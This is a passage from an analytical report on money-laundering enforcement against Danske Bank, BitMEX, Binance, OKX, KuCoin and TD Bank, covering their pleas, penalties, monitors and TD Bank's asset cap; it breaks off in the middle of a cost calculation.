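Danske pleaded guilty on 13 December 2022 to one count of conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion. Prosecutors counted about $850 million in payments to other authorities toward that total. Palma and Milne (2022), in *Danske Bank to pay $2bn penalty for defrauding US banks*, put the shares at about $1.2 billion for the US government, $672 million for Denmark and $178 million for the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission announced a settlement of $413 million, but the amount above $178 million overlapped with the other payments.

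The branch had earned about 1.5 billion kroner directly from non-resident customers, or roughly $270 million at the exchange rates then. Danske therefore paid more than seven times its gross income from the business, a heavy penalty by that measure, although it came nearly seven years after the last accounts closed.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, the bank received full credit for cooperating because it handed over its internal findings and made foreign witnesses available. Its failure to report itself promptly counted against it. Skadden's *Key Takeaways From Danske Bank's Settlement of DOJ and SEC Fraud Charges* (2022) explains that prosecutors would normally have required a monitor but did not because the Danish supervisor had already appointed an independent expert.

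In January 2023, a judge sentenced the bank to three years' probation. Danske had to certify its compliance and report potential AML failures, according to Money Laundering News' *Factual Statement Is a Tale of Whistleblowing*. Any executive with a failing compliance score would also automatically lose that year's bonus, a rule that HSBC's final agreement lacked.

Danske Bank (2025) announced on 15 December 2025 that the probation had ended. Bloomberg Law's *Danske Bank Says DoJ Probation Over Estonia Scandal Has Ended* (2025) reported that the bank's chief executive, Carsten Egeriis, said the scandal had transformed its culture. The end of probation closed the American case but does not prove his claim.

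### Did leaving remove the risk?

Danske left the Baltic states in stages. It closed the non-resident portfolio by early 2016 and in April 2018 limited its Baltic business to Nordic customers and international companies with strong Nordic ties. In February 2019 the Estonian supervisor ordered it to close its Estonian branch, and Danske announced that it would also stop banking in Latvia and Lithuania. The branch closed later that year.

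The order to close the branch came too late to stop the suspicious payments. Finantsinspektsioon's *Factsheet* (2019) shows that non-residents had €8.6 million on deposit at the branch at the end of 2018. Customers in the portfolio had held about €1 billion four years earlier. Danske lost a business with €1.2 billion in assets, so the closure was more a punishment than a protective measure.

Some of the risk had probably moved elsewhere in the meantime. Danske's non-resident customers held 40% of all non-resident deposits in Estonia at the end of 2014, which implies a national total of about €2.5 billion. A year later, Danske had closed almost all of its non-resident portfolio, but the national total was still €2.4 billion. Other banks must have gained nearly as much as Danske lost, though not necessarily from the same customers. The total then halved by the end of 2017, so any shift to other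 banks in Estonia may not have lasted. Deposit totals are also a poor measure of money that customers moved through accounts quickly, and the Estonian figures exclude money that went to banks abroad.

Danske's records show displacement more directly. When an American bank objected to one shell company in 2012, the branch replied that the company no longer had an account, but its owner still had three others there. When a correspondent bank withdrew in 2015, Danske sent the payments through another. An exit reduces the risk only if someone also stops the customer from returning through a different company or bank.

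Danske's Baltic rivals were also investigated, with much milder results. The Justice Department closed its inquiry into Swedbank without taking action, though New York's regulator continued its own, according to Willkie's *DOJ ends its AML investigation of Swedbank without enforcement* (2026). SEB, another Swedish bank, settled with an American regulator for $33 million over past controls at its Baltic units, according to Деловые ведомости's *SEB поставил точку в расследовании об отмывании денег в Балтии* (2026).

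### Executives and supervisors

Bruun & Hjejle concluded that some employees had breached their duties but that Borgen, the chairman and the board of directors had not breached their legal obligations to the bank. The firm advised Danske on other matters and did not present its inquiry as fully independent. Danish prosecutors brought preliminary charges against Borgen in 2019 and dropped them in 2021. In Estonia, suspicion centred on branch staff, and Danske reported eight former employees to the police, although its investigators could not establish how far staff had criminally colluded with customers.

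Danish courts have convicted managers of a much smaller bank, Københavns Andelskasse. In June 2026 a former director received a suspended five-month prison sentence with community service for inadequate AML controls, according to B.T.'s *Tidligere direktør i andelskasse straffes for mangelfuld hvidvaskkontrol* (2026). Another former director had confessed and was sentenced in May. Responsibility may be easier to prove in a small bank than in one like Danske, where reports lost detail as they passed through up to five levels of management.

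Large banks can also do well by going to trial. Danish prosecutors sought 6.6 billion kroner from Nordea for breaches of anti-money-laundering law. Jyllands-Posten's *Nordea får millionbøde i sag om brud på hvidvaskregler* (2026) reported that a Copenhagen court acquitted the bank of most charges in November 2026 and fined it 155 million kroner. The facts differed from those in Danske's case, but the result suggests that authorities can gain a lot by negotiating a plea.

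The Estonian and Danish supervisors both blamed the bank. Finantsinspektsioon's *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018) argues that the bank's investigation confirmed what Estonian inspectors had been finding since 2007. The inspectors had criticised the branch repeatedly, but their 2009 follow-up was milder, and their decisive inspection came only in 2014. The Danish FSA acknowledges that it passed on Danske's assurances to its Estonian counterpart in 2007. In 2012 it also wrote to the Federal Reserve to support the bank's New York application. Its first formal sanction over Estonia was a reprimand in March 2016, after the portfolio had closed.

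In 2019 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's national bank supervisors, investigated the Danish and Estonian supervisors. Its staff drafted a finding that both had broken EU law. That April the authority's board, whose voting members are the national supervisors themselves, rejected the draft, and the authority closed the case.

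## BitMEX and Binance: exchanges that grew without checking customers

A cryptocurrency exchange is a website where customers hold and trade digital currencies such as bitcoin. HSBC and Danske Bank had compliance departments that failed, but BitMEX and Binance began with almost no controls and let people trade after giving only an email address. Both companies were based offshore but served many Americans, which brought them under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). The companies and their founders eventually pleaded guilty, whereas prosecutors had charged no individuals when they settled with HSBC.

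### BitMEX, the first criminal test

BitMEX sold derivatives, contracts that let customers bet on the price of bitcoin, often with borrowed money. In October 2020 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued the exchange, and prosecutors in Manhattan charged its founders, Arthur Hayes, Benjamin Delo and Samuel Reed. The company settled with the CFTC and FinCEN in August 2021. FinCEN's case covered BitMEX's failure to identify customers, run an anti-money-laundering (AML) programme and file suspicious activity reports (SARs).

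BitMEX's three founders pleaded guilty in early 2022 to wilfully failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme, and each agreed to pay $10 million. Hayes received six months of home detention and two years' probation, while Delo and Reed received only probation. The company pleaded guilty to a Bank Secrecy Act offence in July 2024, and a judge fined it $100 million the following January. President Trump pardoned the founders in March 2025.

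In October 2020, soon after BitMEX was charged, a Binance employee asked the chief compliance officer to exempt a large American trading firm from questions about its US ties and its owner's passport. The officer replied that "the Bitmex incident has made management more cautious" and asked whether the business team still wanted to go ahead, but he approved the exemption the same day, according to FinCEN's 2023 order against Binance.

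### Trading with an email address

Changpeng Zhao launched Binance in July 2017. By March 2018 it was the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, with almost 8 million users, according to a settlement notice from OFAC (2023), the Treasury's sanctions office. In 2021 it handled about $9.5 trillion in trades, roughly half of all spot trading on company-run exchanges.

A foreign business that moves money for customers must follow the BSA if it does a substantial part of its business in the United States. Binance therefore had 90 days from its launch to set up an AML programme and 180 days to register with FinCEN. It had no written programme for a year and never registered. Over the next six years more than a million Americans used its main site, Binance.com.

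Until August 2021, new Binance customers could open an account with an email address and withdraw up to two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. Existing customers could keep trading without identifying themselves until May 2022. By its own count, Binance had four times as many unidentified American users as identified ones.

Criminals could avoid giving a name by keeping each transaction under the limit. In August 2018 a contractor warned Binance that a group of hackers, who had stolen more than $130 million, seemed to be cashing out in amounts just under two bitcoin. BestMixer, a service that blended customers' bitcoin to hide its origin, moved over $40 million through Binance in thousands of transfers of between 1.9 and 2 bitcoin. Thieves who robbed the Zaif exchange in 2018 did the same with more than $9.5 million. A senior Binance manager called the activity "a type of standard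 money laundering" and advised against spending more effort on those accounts.

Binance also did little to test its controls. Its first independent review, in March 2020, covered 31 accounts and excluded every customer who had not gone through identity checks. The reviewers tested no transactions.

### How Binance kept its American customers

FinCEN's order gives the fullest account of how Binance kept American customers. Binance admitted the facts in its criminal plea, but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings. Much of FinCEN's evidence, however, consists of messages that Binance's own staff wrote.

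For its first two years, Binance did nothing to keep Americans off its main site. In June 2019 it announced that it would block them, and in September it opened a separate American exchange, Binance.US, which registered with FinCEN. The block on the main site relied on IP addresses, which show roughly where a device is connecting from. A person with an American IP address could get past it by declaring that they were not American. Until January 2021 Binance accepted these declarations even when its own records contradicted them. In August 2019 it told a state regulator that staff also checked the documents of users who hid their location. Binance had no such check, and most users had not submitted any documents.

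Binance gave its biggest traders more direct help. Its "VIP" customers produced between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading revenue in 2019, and American VIPs at times paid 15% to 20% of all its transaction fees. In a series of meetings that summer, senior managers worked out how to keep them:

- If an American VIP had already submitted documents that showed its US ties, staff would contact it privately and ask for new documents from an offshore company.
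- If only the IP address gave the customer away, staff would encourage it to use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

Binance staff started with the 22 most active American VIPs. Zhao said the aim was to limit Binance's losses while making "the US regulatory authorities not trouble us". A manager assured him that staff would change the customers' details offline and leave no work order. Some employees used false names when they called customers because they feared the plan would leak.

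Binance then hid the results from some of its own staff. In late 2020 a senior manager had the country code for American users changed from "U.S." to "UNKWN" in the company's database. The next monthly finance report no longer listed the United States, and showed about the same share of users coming from an unknown country. That October an employee told Zhao that an American trading firm was connecting through Tokyo. Zhao asked the employee to warn the firm not to connect from an American address, and added, "Don't leave anything in writing."

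The trading firm that the compliance chief exempted in October 2020 had sent Binance a photograph of an employee's American passport almost three years earlier. The firm was one of the ten largest traders supplying the exchange with buy and sell orders. In late 2021 Binance moved the firm's fee discounts to a new company in the British Virgin Islands, although Binance's own rules barred companies with majority American ownership. Binance finally removed the firm as part of its settlement with FinCEN.

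Other Americans reached Binance through brokers. Binance let some brokers open unlimited sub-accounts for their clients. It did not identify these clients, and until the end of 2021 it did not require the brokers to confirm that they checked them. One affiliate of an American trading firm changed its registration with Binance three times and then moved to a broker, which promised the affiliate that it "wouldn't have to KYC with the exchange". Binance still had about 100 of these brokers in November 2022. Of the roughly half that FinCEN examined, six were American firms, 16 showed clear signs of serving Americans, and 22 appeared to place no restrictions on American clients.

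Binance estimated that American businesses traded more than $35 billion on its main site in one month in late 2021, two years after it had promised to block them.

FinCEN also concluded that Binance had set up Binance.US partly as a decoy. In 2018 senior managers received two presentations proposing an American company that would attract regulators' attention and "insulate Binance" from them. Management sent a message to the person who had written them, rejecting the plan. After Binance.US opened, the compliance chief wrote that regulators could now use it to punish Binance for its past. The chief financial officer replied that this was one of the purposes of having it. Their remarks suggest that at least two executives saw Binance.US as a way to protect Binance, but the evidence that Binance deliberately kept its American VIPs is much stronger.

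### The reports Binance never filed

Binance filed no suspicious activity reports in its first six years. FinCEN identified well over 100,000 transactions that it should have reported. Binance's compliance chief told staff that senior management's policy was to never report anything suspicious, and a Treasury release attributes that policy to the chief executive.

Binance staff knew that the lack of customer checks suited criminals. One compliance employee joked that the exchange needed a banner telling people who were struggling to launder drug money to "come to Binance we got cake for you".

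The unreported payments included more than $250 million in direct transactions with Hydra, a Russian online market for drugs and stolen data. At least 25 customers received over $1 million each from Hydra. In July 2020, Binance staff discussed a valuable client who had dealt with Hydra. They proposed warning him to be more careful and letting him return with a new account, because the old one was "tainted".

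That same month an outside contractor flagged accounts associated with the terrorist groups ISIS and Hamas. The compliance chief told staff to check whether the customer was a VIP. If he was, they were to close the account but let him take his money, and tell him that a compliance tool had flagged him. Binance also had a written procedure for alerting VIPs to police inquiries. Staff were not to tell a customer to run, since Binance could be sued, but they could say that someone had investigated the account, which was "usually a good enough hint".

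Binance sometimes helped the police. It worked with Israeli authorities to seize money linked to Hamas, and it acted to protect a ransomware victim. But for years it refused to comply with American subpoenas unless agents first promised to cover any losses Binance suffered as a result. Helping on request is also a poor substitute for filing SARs, because investigators can only ask about customers they already know of.

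### Trades between Americans and Iranians

Binance's software matched buyers with sellers by price and time, regardless of where they lived. Both Americans and Iranians used the platform, so Binance was bound to pair some of them and break US sanctions.

In August 2018 Binance's compliance chief told a colleague that the exchange still served Iranian customers but had to do it "non-openly". A month later he told his deputy that Zhao knew about the Iranian customers and allowed them. The deputy wrote that Zhao kept saying compliance was there "to make Binance APPEAR compliant". In October the compliance chief warned Zhao that American authorities might investigate if they found evidence of users from sanctioned countries.

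OFAC counted 1,667,153 trades in breach of sanctions between August 2017 and October 2022, worth about $706 million. They involved users in Iran, Syria, North Korea, Cuba and occupied parts of Ukraine. The Justice Department's release on the IRS website gives a higher figure, $898 million, even though it covers only trades between Americans and people living in Iran, over a slightly shorter period. Neither agency explained the difference in its announcement.

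OFAC put these trades at less than 0.0028% of Binance's total volume and estimated that Binance had earned only a few hundred thousand dollars from them. The exchange gained far more from avoiding the controls that would have stopped them, because those controls would also have shut out its American VIP customers.

Binance also misled the financial firms it dealt with. In June 2018 its compliance chief told a financial institution, on a due-diligence form, that Binance blocked connections from sanctioned countries. Danske's staff had given American banks similar assurances, but prosecutors did not need to charge Binance with fraud because it was already subject to the BSA.

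### The November 2023 settlement

On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty in Seattle to three charges. The Justice Department's *United States v. Changpeng Zhao* lists them as conspiring to violate the Bank Secrecy Act and to operate without registering, failing to register as a money transmitter, and breaking sanctions law. The company agreed to pay $4.316 billion, with $2.51 billion in forfeiture and a $1.81 billion fine.

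Three other agencies settled on the same day. Their penalties overlapped heavily with the Justice Department's and with one another.

| Agency | Penalty | How the penalty was reduced or credited |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $4.316 billion | About $1.8 billion credited towards the other agencies' settlements |
| FinCEN | $3.4 billion | $2.47 billion credited and $150 million suspended, leaving $780 million to pay |
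| OFAC | $968.6 million | $898.6 million covered by the payment to the Justice Department, leaving $70 million |
| CFTC | $1.35 billion, plus $1.35 billion in trading fees to give up | Included in the overall total of about $4.3 billion |

The total was about 2.7 times the $1.6 billion in profit that Binance made from American users between August 2017 and October 2022, so by that measure Binance lost money. But the American traders had helped it attract customers elsewhere, because people prefer an exchange where they can always find someone to trade with. FinCEN concluded that avoiding the rules had helped Binance reach about five times the daily volume of its nearest competitor, a lead that the settlement did not take away.

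The agencies disagreed about how well Binance had cooperated. OFAC credited it with substantial cooperation and prompt answers. FinCEN said Binance gave incomplete responses and caused unreasonable delays, which reflected its "disdain for regulatory obligations". FinCEN also noted some recent improvement. Prosecutors took 20% off the lowest fine in the guideline range but withheld full credit, partly because Binance had been slow to hand over recordings of meetings where executives discussed American law.

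Besides paying a penalty, Binance accepted three main obligations to FinCEN. It had to leave the United States completely, which included reviewing its 35 most lucrative customers every year for American ties. It had to pay for a review of its transactions from 2018 to 2022 and then file the missing suspicious activity reports. It also had to have an outside consultant test its AML programme, including whether the VIP team or the chief executive's office could overrule compliance staff.

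Two monitors oversee Binance. The Justice Department required one for three years, and Daodu (2026), in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*, expects that appointment to end in May 2027. FinCEN required the other for five years, and that monitor's work also covers Binance's settlements with the other agencies. The FinCEN monitor must report misconduct by senior managers directly to FinCEN, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether Binance is improving.

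FinCEN's monitor does not check whether Binance files U.S. suspicious activity reports on new transactions. The exemption makes sense if Binance has left the United States, because it would no longer have to file them. If American money continued to reach the platform through offshore companies or brokers, the monitor would have to detect it by other means.

FinCEN alone decides whether Binance has broken the agency's order. If it finds a breach, it can collect the suspended $150 million, reopen the case and seek the maximum penalty. OFAC can pursue a further penalty of up to $592 billion, which it calculated as the legal maximum. No company could pay that sum, so in practice the threat depends on whether officials are willing to close Binance or shrink it.

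### Zhao's plea and sentence

Zhao lived outside the United States but flew to Seattle to plead guilty in person, admitting that he had caused Binance to operate without an effective AML programme. Attorney General Merrick Garland said the Justice Department charged him because companies act only through the people who run them, according to the department's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks Announcing Binance and CEO Guilty*.

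Zhao resigned as chief executive the same day, and Richard Teng, a former regulator in Abu Dhabi, replaced him, according to *Binance Enters 5-Year Monitorship, Triggers ‘Historic’ Penalty* (2023). The plea agreement barred Zhao from managing Binance for three years after the appointment of a monitor, Blockworks reported in *Here are the details of Binance and Changpeng Zhao’s plea deal*. It did not require him to sell the company.

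The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Motion on Proposed Plea Proceedings* (2023) records that Binance founder Changpeng Zhao agreed to recommend a $50 million fine. He also agreed to pay the CFTC $150 million, according to A&O Shearman's *Historic Penalties For Cryptocurrency Exchange’s AML-Related Violations* (2023). FindKnowDo's *Binance Settles Multiple Enforcement Actions* reported that the former compliance chief, who had helped run the scheme, settled with the CFTC for $1.5 million.

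Zhao faced up to ten years in prison. He had given up his right to appeal any sentence of 18 months or less, according to American Banker's *Binance and CEO plead guilty, agree to pay billions in fines*. Prosecutors asked for three years, but in April 2024 the judge sentenced him to four months. He served the sentence, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

Zhao's four-month prison sentence was heavier than any BitMEX founder's, and far heavier than any punishment given to anyone at HSBC. He had once told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". After his sentencing, a founder weighing the same choice could reasonably conclude that breaking the law now carried some risk of prison, but could also see that Zhao had kept his stake in the world's largest exchange.

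### OKX and KuCoin

Two more large exchanges pleaded guilty in early 2025, both to operating as unlicensed money transmitters. KuCoin agreed in January to pay about $297 million and to leave the United States for at least two years. Its two founders received deferred prosecution agreements that required them to give up their roles in the company. OKX agreed in February to pay about $504 million, and prosecutors charged nobody at the company.

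KuCoin and OKX kept serving Americans long after the BitMEX charges of October 2020. KuCoin did not require customers to identify themselves until the middle of 2023, and OKX's offence continued into 2024, after Binance had pleaded guilty. The BitMEX case had clearly not frightened the rest of the industry into complying. The later pleas may have had more effect, but an exchange that quietly stopped serving Americans to avoid prosecution would not appear in the court records.

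### What happened at Binance afterwards

Binance kept growing after its plea. It had about 120 million users at the end of 2022 and more than 300 million by 2026. By its own account, it had also built a compliance staff of over 1,500. In 2026, new evidence emerged about how well its compliance controls worked.

On 14 September 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan asked a court to let them seize $61 million in cryptocurrency from ten wallets. Prosecutors allege that two Chinese companies, Blessed Trust and Hexa Whale, used Binance accounts to move money from sales of sanctioned Iranian oil, but Binance is not a defendant. According to Daodu, the wider network of wallets handled more than $1.5 billion.

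A week later, news broke that the same office was investigating Binance with the Justice Department's Criminal Division. The central question was whether Binance knowingly allowed the trades, according to *Binance under US investigation for alleged Iran sanctions violations*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Binance replied that it had zero tolerance for sanctions violations and cooperated fully with law enforcement. Investors seemed unworried, as BNB, the digital currency associated with Binance, rose 7% that week.

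In October the department was also reviewing whether Binance had kept to its 2023 agreement, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). Tysen Duva, who heads the Criminal Division, confirmed that the inquiry was continuing but did not say that Binance had broken the agreement. Prosecutors have not charged Binance or its employees in these inquiries, and may never do so.

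In June, before the prosecutors' case became public, a group of Democratic senators led by Adam Schiff pressed the Treasury and the Justice Department for updates on their oversight of Binance, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*.

The amount of Iranian money involved is disputed. Binance says it removed Blessed Trust in January 2026 after examining where the company's money came from. Its review found that about $126 million had passed through several wallets before reaching ones linked to Iran, including up to $24 million that reached wallets tied to the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's elite military force. Binance says none of its accounts traded directly with an Iranian entity.

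A New York Times investigation published on 1 December gave a much larger figure. Binance's own investigators had linked $1.7 billion in transfers over two years to Iranian wallets, including about $1.2 billion from four accounts associated with Blessed Trust, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Investigators Link $1.7 Billion in Transfers to Iranian Wallets* (2026). The Blessed Trust transfers alone are more than nine times what Binance had disclosed. The two counts may use different rules for when to attribute money to its original sender after it has passed through several wallets. Neither figure is a reliable measure of how much reached Iran until Binance or prosecutors publish the tracing.

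The Times also reported that Binance had sidelined compliance staff examining a partner linked to the Iranian transfers. Binance denied suppressing compliance concerns and said it was reviewing its procedures, according to Whale Alert's *NYT alleges Binance processed illicit transactions after U.S. settlement* (2026). In a separate matter, company records showed that Binance knew of some suspicious transactions by a Latin American executive before dismissing him. Binance later referred its findings to the Justice Department, International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) reported.

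If the reports are right, Binance has made an important change since 2019. It now has investigators who trace suspicious money through its accounts and record what they find, whereas its former compliance chief told staff not to report it. It is still unclear whether managers act on findings that involve a valuable customer or colleague. FinCEN's monitor is supposed to test this, but the public has not seen the results.

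## TD Bank, 2024: a guilty plea and a limit on growth

On 10 October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay about $3.09 billion. TD Bank is the American arm of Toronto-Dominion, Canada's second-largest bank, and has more than 1,100 branches along the East Coast. Criminals had carried drug money and other illegal cash into those branches for years, sometimes after bribing staff. As part of the settlement, the OCC, the bank's main American supervisor, also capped its total assets, a sanction missing from the HSBC, Danske Bank and Binance deals.

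### The flat compliance budget

Toronto-Dominion's executives expected every department, including anti-money-laundering (AML), to keep its budget level from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". According to the statement of facts that TD Bank accepted from the U.S. Department of Justice, the AML department spent less on its American work in 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose about 26%. In 2019 the group's AML chief wrote to a senior executive about the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the American budget stayed much the same. The chief and the officer who ran the American programme both listed keeping costs flat as an achievement in their annual self-assessments.

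FinCEN found that TD Bank had knowingly spent an order of magnitude less on AML than its peers. In 2018, more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review. When a senior executive questioned in 2019 whether the department had enough resources, the AML chief responded in part by looking for ways to scale back "investigative rigor". For a long period, one employee handled all the requests to close suspicious retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers moved $5.16 billion through accounts the bank had already decided to close.

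Regulators had punished TD Bank for similar failures before. In 2013 it paid $37.5 million to the OCC and FinCEN after failing to report roughly $900 million in suspicious transactions connected with a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. FinCEN's director said at the time that poorly resourced and trained staff were unacceptable in such a critical role.

A penalty against another bank did not change TD Bank's practices either. In February 2018 the Justice Department settled with an American competitor, partly because that bank had stopped testing whether its alert thresholds were set too high. TD's staff studied the case and understood the reason for the penalty. A compliance executive told an internal committee that TD always compared itself with such cases and that it did test its thresholds, but by then it had largely stopped. Over the next four years TD tested only one of its roughly 40 monitoring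 rules.

### What the software did not check

TD Bank installed its monitoring software in 2008 with the supplier's standard rules. From about 2011 the software did not check any domestic ACH transfers, the electronic payments that Americans use for wages and bills. It also did not check most cheques or any transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it left unchecked 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, a total of 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. Most were probably innocent, so the total, like that for HSBC's unmonitored wires from Mexico, shows the size of the gap in monitoring rather than the amount of crime the bank handled.

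Employees repeatedly proposed ways to close the gap, but their managers turned them down. Every new rule produces alerts that the bank has to pay someone to read. From 2014 until late 2022, the bank added no rules and removed at least nine. In 2013, it had stopped updating the list of high-risk countries that its software monitored. When staff later proposed changes to the list, managers approved only those that would not increase the number of alerts.

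TD Bank's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, was almost useless. The bank introduced Zelle in 2017 and three years later added it to two rules designed for wire transfers. One rule flagged incoming payments of $10,000 within five business days, but Zelle limited personal customers to $10,000 in 30 days. The rules therefore covered activity that could hardly ever happen. Executives still told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle.

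Customer checks had a similar gap. In September 2019 a committee of senior executives learned that the bank had never given 1.6 million customers a risk rating. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. According to FinCEN, the committee recommended against a special effort to fix the problem, partly because it would compete with other projects, and discussed how staff should align what they told regulators.

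### Three laundering networks

Three networks moved about $671 million through TD Bank. The largest belonged to Da Ying Sze, known to branch staff as David, who put about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021. He deposited cash at branches into other people's accounts, then moved it out by wire transfer or official bank cheque. On one day in July 2020 he handled $372,000 in cash at a Manhattan branch while the account holder sat in the background. He told investigators that he had tried many banks and that TD Bank's rules were by far the most permissive.

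Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep his transactions moving. Many of them could see what he was doing. When one asked in February 2021 how his activity was not money laundering, a colleague in the back office replied, "oh it 100% is". Some branches reported him to the AML department, but the team that received the reports was understaffed. In August 2020 a manager allowed the team to tell branches they could stop sending reports on customers it already knew about, including Sze's network. Several branch employees took this to mean the bank accepted the activity.

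The head of the American programme also received regular reports that flagged companies in Sze's network for unusual cash activity. She did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives received them too, but she was the only recipient. FinCEN found that her only comment during this period was a request to receive the report quarterly instead of monthly.

TD Bank did file currency transaction reports on Sze's deposits, but 564 of them, covering $412.9 million, left out his name and usually listed the account holder as the person handling the cash. The omission mattered because investigators use these reports to find out who is moving large sums.

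A second network, which claimed to trade in diamonds, gold and jewellery, moved about $123 million through at least five shell companies from March 2021 to March 2023. In 2011 the bank had switched off its rule for flagging large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust it, and did not restore it until late 2022. The rule would have raised about 161 alerts on the network's main account and another 271 on business accounts that Sze controlled. The bank filed no suspicious activity report (SAR) on the jewellery network until law enforcement asked about it in April 2022.

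The remaining network used funnel accounts to move money from the United States to cash machines in Colombia. Five branch employees took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account to open accounts and issue debit cards for this network and others. About $39 million reached Colombia through 194,940 withdrawals from the accounts they opened. One assistant manager opened more than 100 accounts for people who were not present, including one while the branch was closed.

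An internal team had spotted the Colombian pattern in April 2019 and recommended that the bank look for employees who were helping. The bank adopted none of the team's recommendations in the next eighteen months, because managers worried about inconveniencing customers and needing more staff. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD Bank accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. The bank discovered the employees' role only after police arrested one of them in October 2023.

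TD Bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion in transactions. That is the best-known figure in the case, but the failure accounts for only part of the laundering. Sze and the jewellery network brought in cash, which a different rule should have caught. In Sze's case, the branches had already warned the bank, which mainly lacked people to act on the warning.

### The charges and the bill

TD Bank, N.A. pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) lists three aims of the conspiracy: to run an inadequate AML programme, to file inaccurate currency transaction reports and to launder money. The bank's direct parent, TD Bank US Holding Company, pleaded guilty to two offences under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), for the inadequate programme and the inaccurate reports.

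Because of the charges prosecutors chose, the bank's parent paid nearly all of the fine. The sentencing guidelines suggested $300 million to $600 million for the bank, but the parties agreed that the conspiracy law limited its fine to $500,000. The parent paid $1.434 billion under a BSA provision that allows a separate fine for each day of a violation. In a letter to Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice said it had never used that provision before. The department counted 3,587 days at $500,000 each, which comes to $1.79 billion. Subtracting the 20% discount that prosecutors gave for cooperation leaves almost exactly what the parent paid.

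The discount was partial because TD Bank did not tell prosecutors about the gap in its monitoring or about an outside company's warning over the Colombian withdrawals. It also refused requests to keep some of the launderers' accounts open, which investigators sometimes want so they can trace the money.

The bank also forfeited $452.4 million, which combines the $412.9 million in Sze's misreported cash transactions with $39.6 million in laundered money that went to Colombia. Of the $3.09 billion the bank paid in total, the Justice Department collected $1.763 billion, FinCEN $757 million, the OCC $450 million and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million.

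The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) called FinCEN's penalty, $1.3 billion before credits, its largest civil penalty against a bank. TD Bank's combined penalties equalled about 16 months of its American profit, which was $2.3 billion in 2023. HSBC's payment in 2012 was about 11% of a year's profit, although that figure is based on the whole HSBC group rather than its American business alone.

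### Why the bank kept its charter

TD Bank's plea avoided the convictions that can lead the OCC to end a national bank's charter. The bank pleaded guilty only to conspiracy, while its parent company, which had no bank charter, pleaded guilty to the Bank Secrecy Act violations.

Warren (2024), a Democratic senator, called this "absurd legal gymnastics" in a letter to the attorney general three weeks later. She argued that all the violations had happened inside the bank, so the bank should have faced the charges and a public hearing on its future. She also objected that prosecutors had charged no senior executives, and warned that banks would go on treating fines as a cost of doing business.

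The Justice Department replied in December that it had consulted the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the federal deposit insurer and Canada's banking supervisor before choosing the charges. Its policy requires prosecutors to consider the harm to employees, shareholders and others who did nothing wrong. The department did not say whether the charter had influenced its choice of charges, but a lack of evidence does not explain that choice well. The bank admitted that its employees had knowingly conspired to launder money and that $39.6 million of criminal proceeds came from that conspiracy. Those admissions seem to establish most of what prosecutors would need to prove laundering itself.

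Warren's alternative would not necessarily have closed the bank, because the OCC would have had to hold a hearing first. But depositors might have withdrawn their money before the decision, as officials had feared in HSBC's case. Prosecutors found a way to convict a large bank without taking that risk. Because they can choose charges that do not threaten a bank's charter, that threat is also weaker than it appears in the law.

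### How the asset cap works

A bank's assets are mainly loans, investments and cash. When a customer deposits $1,000, the bank's cash rises by $1,000, so a limit on assets also limits how much it can take in deposits. Once the bank reaches the limit, it can make new loans only after old ones are repaid or it sells some assets.

The cap covers the combined assets of the group's two American national banks, TD Bank, N.A. and TD Bank USA, N.A. According to the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024), those assets may not exceed their 30 September 2024 level while the OCC's order lasts. Investment Executive put the limit at $434 billion and noted that it does not apply to TD Securities, the group's investment bank. The cap does not restrict Toronto-Dominion's Canadian business either.

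If the two banks miss the agreed deadline for complying with the order, the OCC can also require them to cut their assets by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, and by up to another 7% for each further year of non-compliance. These cuts are meant to make delay costly, because a bank that has already paid its fine otherwise saves money by repairing its controls slowly.

Other restrictions control what TD Bank does within the limit:

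- It needs the OCC's agreement before it opens a branch or enters a new market.
- It needs the same agreement for every new product until it has improved the way it assesses laundering risk. After that, it needs agreement only for products with medium or high risk.
- Before it pays a dividend or buys back shares, its board must explain to the OCC how much it is spending on repairs and how far they have progressed.

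The dividend rule addresses the flat budget most directly, because directors must now justify compliance spending before they pay dividends to shareholders.

The cap has no end date. To have it lifted, TD Bank must correct every part of its AML programme, from staffing and training to customer checks and testing. An independent firm must assess the whole programme, and the bank must fix any problems the firm finds. The bank must also finish searching for old transactions it should have reported. The OCC then decides whether the bank has complied with the order.

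The two monitors work separately from the cap. Prosecutors oversee the Justice Department's monitor and can extend the three-year term to the end of the plea agreement. The court's role is small because the bank's probation requires it to hire the monitor but not to follow the monitor's recommendations. FinCEN's settlement also requires a review of which employees took part in the misconduct or failed to pass on what they knew. FinCEN had never required such a review before.

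### What a frozen balance sheet costs

A rough calculation shows how the cost of a cap builds up. In 2023 TD Bank earned $2.3 billion on assets of $367 billion, about 0.63 cents per dollar. Suppose that without the cap its assets would have grown by 5% a year from $434 billion, with each year's growth arriving on the first day of that year, and that the extra assets would have earned the same return.

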